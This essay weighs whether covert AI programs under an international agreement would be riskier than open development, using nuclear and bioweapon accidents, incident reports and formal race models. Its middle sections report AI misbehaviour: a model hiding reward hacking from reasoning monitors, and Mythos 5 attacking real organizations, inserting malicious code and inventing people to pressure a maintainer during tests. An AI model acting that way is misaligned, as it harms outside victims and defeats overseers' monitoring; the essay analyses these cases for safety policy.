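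Haste explains much of Mayak's early safety record. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* reports that the plant discharged more than 100 petabecquerels of radioactivity into the Techa River between 1949 and 1956, about 98% of it in the two years after December 1949. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* puts workers' average external dose at around 200 milligray a year or more until 1953, roughly ten times the average that international guidelines now allow for radiation workers. Doses then fell gradually while the plant was still secret, so something other than openness must have made it safer, probably better equipment and less pressure once the Soviet Union had its first bombs.

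Secrecy probably did more harm outside the plant than inside it. People who didn't know that Mayak existed could not object to what it put in their river, or protect themselves after the explosion. Officials did not confirm what had happened until around the end of the Soviet Union.

Less than two weeks after the explosion, a reactor caught fire at Windscale, where Britain had hurried to make plutonium for its own bombs. The British government had also classified much of the work there, but it announced the fire and within days banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometers of farmland. It still kept the full inquiry report from the public for 30 years. Both countries had rushed, but Britain warned people much sooner. Their political systems seem to explain that difference better than the secrecy of the plants does.

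Soviet and Russian authorities have also concealed accidents at sites that everyone knew about. In 1986, they said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion until Swedish instruments picked up the fallout. In 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* reports that atmospheric models traced it to the southern Urals, where Mayak still operates. Russian authorities repeatedly denied that Mayak was involved, and no country has accepted responsibility. If a covert program lost control of an AI model, neighboring countries would have no fallout to measure, so its government would find the accident easier to deny.

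### Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city. Admitting a leak could have meant admitting that the Soviet Union was breaking the biological weapons treaty.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, at first leaned toward the Soviet explanation that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he and his colleagues went to Sverdlovsk. Officials had confiscated many of the medical records, but local doctors had saved some, and the team interviewed victims' families. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the laboratory. Livestock had died farther along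 the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that contaminated meat would not explain.

The cause of the leak is less certain. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports a story that Ken Alibek, a former deputy chief of the Soviet program, heard second-hand. In his telling, one shift removed a clogged air filter and left a note asking the next to replace it, but several hours passed before anyone caught the mistake. If the story is true, the same maintenance error could have happened at a public vaccine factory. Secrecy may have made the error more likely by keeping outside safety inspectors away, and it prevented residents from objecting to having such a laboratory nearby.

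The effect of secrecy after the leak is much clearer. According to Alibek, the military told neither the civilian authorities nor the public, and hospitals heard only that they should prepare for an unspecified infectious disease. People kept falling ill for weeks. Antibiotics work against anthrax if treatment starts early, so a prompt warning would probably have saved lives. Authoritarian rule made the truth easier to suppress, but the treaty gave the government an extra reason to suppress it. A state that had broken an AI agreement would have the same reason to hide the truth if its model harmed people outside the program.

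### A secret program with a good record

The US Navy has operated nuclear reactors at sea since 1955 and still classifies their designs. By its own account, it has never had a reactor accident in more than 7,000 reactor-years. It lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s but attributes neither loss to a reactor accident. On that record, one can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one accident per 2,300 reactor-years. Hyman Rickover, the admiral who ran the reactor program for three decades, interviewed its officers himself, insisted on long technical training and made commanders report problems directly to him.

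The Soviet Navy also kept its reactor designs secret, with very different results. A cooling failure on the submarine K-19 killed eight men within weeks in 1961, and a refueling accident killed ten people in 1985. Both navies hid their technology, so secrecy can't explain the difference. Hurried construction and poor quality control explain more of it.

The American program, however, was never covert in the way a violator's AI program would be. Its existence is public, Congress funds it, and civilian nuclear regulators with security clearances review its designs. The Navy also publishes figures on its workers' radiation exposure. The program kept its technology secret while still allowing outside scrutiny. A covert AI program could copy part of this by setting up its own safety office with the power to stop work, but the office's staff would still depend on the program's leaders for their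 jobs, and perhaps for their freedom.

### What a hidden AI program could keep

Companies that develop AI openly rely on a mixture of practices, most of them voluntary, and on pressure from outsiders.

| Practice | Could a hidden program keep it? |
|---|---|
| Testing its own models | Yes |
| Monitoring what its models do | Yes, if it can spare the chips and staff |
| Holding back a model that fails its tests | Yes, but nobody outside could insist on it |
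| Using published tests and safety research | Yes |
| Evaluation by independent organizations | Mostly no, apart from reviewers inside the secret |
| Publishing reports of incidents | No |
| Warning people whom a model has harmed | Only by risking exposure |
| Letting staff take concerns outside | No |
| Facing criticism from customers, courts and the press | No |

A covert program could hold back a model that failed internal tests, as an open company could, but it would lose more by doing so. A company usually has other models to sell, while a covert program short of chips might have to discard months of computing. Its leaders might also keep using the flawed model for research, since canceling a release protects only customers, and a covert program may have none.

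Google has disclosed a mistake that a hidden program could easily repeat. In October, the company published a longer safety report alongside *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage about a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google had penalized what a model wrote in its reasoning. The model used fewer words associated with reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task. But signs of such shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If both measures cover the same shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone monitoring the run by reading the model's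 reasoning would have thought it was improving.

Google found this by analyzing its own data, and a covert program could do the same. It could also avoid the mistake altogether by reading Google's report.

### How one disclosure led to others

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) July incident shows what outside scrutiny can add. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, models acted 19 times against real people and organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and it found no resulting harm.

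The behavior began on July 25, and nobody at AISI noticed until general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28. Staff stopped the runs within an hour and published an account on August 4. The incident mostly involved another company's model, but it led AISI to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September, AISI reported that Astra attempted similar attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

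In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often concluded for bad reasons that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often. The evaluation covers 100 scenarios, so it does not rest on the July incident alone.

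A hidden program could read all of this and test its own model for the same fault, but nobody outside would check its conclusions.

Preparing for outside review also led Anthropic to an incident that it had missed. In July the company had searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models broke into real systems. In August, while gathering records for the evaluators at METR, Anthropic discovered a set that the search had overlooked. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which the company found before METR had examined anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

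The first incidents affected three organizations, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). If a covert program's model did something similar, the victims might never find out, because the only people who knew would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

However, secrecy might have prevented these incidents. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. A covert program has an extra reason to isolate its models, since a model that attacked a public website might expose the program. It might therefore have fewer accidents of this kind than an open company, but respond much worse to those that occurred.

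### Visible developers also cut corners

All these incidents happened at organizations with public reputations to protect. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the "common failure was that they weren't being monitored". On July 21, AISI had published its own warning about an earlier test, in which a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. Four days later, Mythos 5 began its attacks in a test that still had open internet access and no live monitoring.

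One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an unreleased research model, and the company says its pre-release audits did not lead it to expect misbehavior this severe. It first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it had believed them too readily. A hidden program could make the same error and correct it as Anthropic did, by rerunning parts of the test with clearer evidence that the targets were real.

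Published research narrows the gap further. AISI gives away testing software, and Anthropic released the full record of Mythos 5's worst incident for others to study. But test results vary between models. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer Anthropic models did so about 30% of the time. A covert program would have little idea how its own model compared until it ran the test itself.

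Visible companies can also ignore their critics. Cheng points out that Anthropic's public list of its highest-priority safety goals contained no goal for alignment. An outsider could notice the omission because the list was public, but Anthropic didn't have to change the list in response.

### Evidence that could settle the question

Comparing accident counts would give the wrong answer, because a company that reports every incident looks more dangerous than a secret program that reports none. The secret program's accidents may stay hidden for decades, as Mayak's did. Records of near misses would be more useful if historians could get them from both kinds of program.

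The explanations predict different patterns in those records. If compartmentalization was the cause, near misses should have fallen when managers told workers what they were handling, even if deadlines stayed the same. If haste was the cause, near misses should have clustered before deadlines, whether or not workers knew what they were handling. If authoritarian government was the main cause, Soviet factories that weren't secret should have been about as dangerous as secret ones doing similar work. Chernobyl is consistent with the last prediction, but one accident isn't enough to establish it.

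An AI company could estimate how many serious problems its own staff miss by giving them and an outside team the same model and records, having the two teams work separately, and comparing what they find. Suppose, using invented figures, that the staff find 20 problems and the outsiders find 15, including 12 of the staff's 20, or 60%. If the outsiders found the same share of all the problems, the total is about 25, and the staff missed about five. The real total would probably be higher than this estimate, because problems that are hard for one team to find are usually hard for the other.

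METR's investigation of Anthropic could provide some of this evidence. The agreement lasts at least eight weeks. It lets METR see records from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. If METR finds little that Anthropic had missed, that would suggest a hidden program loses less by doing without outside evaluators. The result would still come from a company whose staff knew outsiders would check their work.

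## Whether a slower hidden program means less risk overall

A hidden program can be slower than an open one and still be more dangerous, so anyone judging an AI agreement has to weigh the delay against the added danger. The comparison needs four probabilities:

- r_o, the chance of a catastrophe if developers keep racing openly
- r_a, the chance if the agreement holds and no covert program gets ahead
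- r_c, the chance if a covert program is the first to build dangerous AI
- p, the chance that a covert program does get there first

With the agreement, the total risk is (1 − p) × r_a + p × r_c. If r_c is higher than r_a, this total is lower than r_o when:

p < (r_o − r_a) / (r_c − r_a)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that r_o is 20%, r_a is 5% and r_c is 60%. The threshold is then 15/55, or about 27%. The Plan A team's 10% estimate for a covert project is well below that threshold and would give a total risk of 10.5%, about half the risk of open racing.

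The threshold depends heavily on r_o. If open racing carried a 10% risk, the threshold would be 9%, and the estimated 10% chance that a covert program wins would be slightly too high for an agreement to reduce risk. If a covert program were no more dangerous than open racing, the threshold would be 100%, and an agreement would help however likely a covert program was to win. Two people who think secrecy makes AI development reckless can therefore disagree about whether an agreement would help, because one of them thinks open racing is nearly as reckless.

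### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats p as fixed, but an agreement can lower it by discouraging governments from trying. Suppose three governments each have an independent 10% chance of getting there first in secret. Then p is about 27%, right at the threshold. If the shortage of chips leads two of them not to try, p falls to 10%.

The formula also has no term for time. A covert program that finishes ten years later can use ten more years of published safety research. If that cut r_c from 60% to 40%, the threshold would rise from 27% to 43%. But a longer agreement also gives covert programs more chances. If the chance were a constant 2% a year, p would pass 27% in the sixteenth year. p might grow more slowly if hidden chips wear out, or faster if algorithms keep improving.

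Finally, the formula counts catastrophes but leaves out the effects of a covert program that succeeds. Its sponsor might keep control of the AI and use it to dominate other countries. An open race could end the same way, so counting this outcome as a catastrophe would raise both r_o and r_c.

### What models of races predict

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how several teams competing to build the first powerful AI trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

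Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given what the others choose. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by neglecting safety.

The table applies their formulas to three examples. "Private" means that each team knows only its own capability, and "public" means that every team knows every team's capability.

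| Example | Disaster risk, nothing known | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first example, more information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind. With e at 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. In the third example, where the teams are less hostile and capability matters less, public information is safer than private.

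The first example doesn't show that hidden programs are safer, because the model gives every team the same range of capabilities and the same information. Under Plan A, a covert program would have far fewer chips than its lawful rivals and could read their research, while they might not know it existed. None of the three cases describes that situation. The number of teams is more relevant to an agreement. With private information, µ = 2 and e = 1, going from five teams to two halves the risk. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust an agreement needs.

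In their model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They call the race more decisive when a small lead makes victory more certain. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level and m is decisiveness, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is:

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

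A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 10. In the main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, public information is safer because states that can see they are far apart compete less.

They think decisiveness tends to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their research. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily and taking more risks. If AI follows the same pattern, telling rivals how capable each program is would be safest early in an agreement and might become dangerous as the programs approached superintelligence.

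Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster. Every state then puts less effort into safety, because its own caution protects it less. This version fits hidden programs better, since a hidden program could lose control of an AI model without ever taking the lead. The chance p would not include that danger.

A program that is far behind might have little reason to take risks. In another model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. This result is reassuring about a small covert program under Plan A, but less so about one run by a capable and very hostile state.

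Bostrom argues that open AI research would shrink the leader's margin, because developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in their chips and data. A leader that needed six more months to make its system safe might then lose the race by taking them. He sees little harm in sharing safety techniques, but more in publishing advanced code near the end of a race.

Openness helps a small hidden program most when only one idea is still missing. Suppose everyone shares the same knowledge, and a program's chance of finding that idea is proportional to its research effort. A program with 0.5% of the lawful projects' effort would have about a 0.5% chance of finding it first. If each program had to make every discovery itself, the small program's chance would be much lower.

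These models are all theoretical, and nobody has tested them on AI programs. They are more useful for identifying what could make secrecy dangerous than for estimating r_c.

### Fear of an unseen rival

A government can start racing merely because it suspects a covert program exists. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute some of the Manhattan Project's risk-taking to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb.

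They also cite the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. In 1961, American officials learned that the Soviet Union had only four, while the United States had 40. But the United States kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965, so the mistaken belief can't explain the whole buildup.

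Inspections reduce this fear but can't remove it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has a covert program, and its inspectors would find such a program 70% of the time. If they find nothing, the government should still put the chance at about 11%.

It might then ask for more access, which could start a cycle that *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes. In that cycle, states restrict inspections because they fear spying, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more intrusive inspections. In early 1963, Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. They disagreed about other things too, but the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the hardest to verify.

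Frightened governments might also sabotage rival AI projects instead of racing them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project aimed at it. Like other threats of punishment, this doesn't work against a project that nobody has found.

Supporters of Plan A can reply that a government with a large lawful lead has less reason to panic. If the lawful projects have 200 times as much research computing as any plausible covert one, the government can tolerate some doubt. MIRI's draft offers no such lead, so it depends more on finding violations early. Daley warns that if inspectors detect a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model, they have "information, not a warning".

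### The "dry tinder" objection

An agreement can also collapse openly. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that Plan A would make a collapse more dangerous by letting chips accumulate while governments hold back progress on algorithms. He compares the chips to dry tinder stored in a city threatened by fire.

In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times as fast as without the extra chips. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, and a year of progress might take less than a day. Developers could also start using any published algorithms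 that the deal had banned.

One reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that more chips can't shorten every step, since researchers who have to wait a week for the result of an experiment can't learn from it any sooner. The 600-fold figure is therefore probably too high, but even a much smaller speed-up would leave governments little time to react.

Davidson says how much this objection matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the deal. If extinction was already 99% likely, a faster explosion could hardly make things worse. If the risk was only 10%, because a chip shortage would have prevented an explosion, the stockpile could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

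The break-even formula can include collapse. If q is the chance that the deal collapses and r_b is the risk afterward, the total risk is:

(1 − p − q) × r_a + p × r_c + q × r_b

The Plan A team puts q at roughly 50% and p at 10%. With those estimates and the invented risks used earlier, the agreement lowers total risk only if r_b, the risk from racing after the agreement collapses, is below 24%. That limit is only 4 percentage points above the 20% risk of open racing in this example.

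The planners' answer is the threat described earlier, that each country could destroy the other's data centers if the deal broke down. American data centers would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running.

Davidson doubts that this would work. Detecting a violation or destroying the data centers might take days, by which time the violator could have copied its model elsewhere. He worries most that leaders would not go through with it. They would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The fear of retaliation that makes each side hold back in nuclear deterrence would here discourage leaders from acting against the violator.

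China would have another reason to hesitate. Under Plan A, it would have slightly more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. If both sides destroyed everything except their protected reserves, it would have about a tenth as much as the United States.

Davidson would start by restricting chips and letting algorithms improve slowly, although he isn't sure that this is safer. Governments could add chips later more easily than they could persuade owners to destroy them. But covert programs can copy algorithms. He suggests better security, methods that work only at large scale, and software designed to run badly on a covert program's hardware. If his approach doubled p to 20% and left q at 50%, r_b would have to be below 13% for the agreement to lower total risk. However, having fewer chips might make a collapse less likely.

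A more drastic option is to dismantle the chip industry. In the AI Futures Project discussion, the skeptic who favored this estimated that rebuilding the industry and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to revive a failed deal. But a small hidden stock of chips would matter much more in the meantime.

### A supervised shadow project

Under MIRI's draft, the shadow project that Scher discusses would imitate a covert program to show what it might have achieved. Such a project is less necessary under Plan A, because lawful projects would already show what can be done with far more chips than a covert program would have.

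In the MIRI post, Scher points out that if international supervision could make superintelligence research safe, nobody would need to ban it. He thinks supervision would reduce the risk of losing control, but not enough.

The main difficulty is that the shadow project can give a warning only if it reaches a dangerous capability before the hidden program does. If it uses fewer chips or weaker methods than the hidden program, the warning may come too late. If it uses more chips or better methods, the authorities might be the first to build what they are trying to prevent. They could stop the project at a lower level of capability and extrapolate, but they would then learn less about any sudden jump beyond that level. The project's discoveries could also leak to the hidden program it was meant to imitate.

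The project's benefit would come mostly from preventing panic. Suppose it lowered the chance of the agreement collapsing from 50% to 40%, and the risk was 20% after a collapse and 5% otherwise. That would reduce total risk by 1.5 percentage points, so the project would be worthwhile only if it added less risk than that. The project could also make a collapse more likely. If the team made rapid progress, governments that had only suspected a covert program might conclude that they had to race it.
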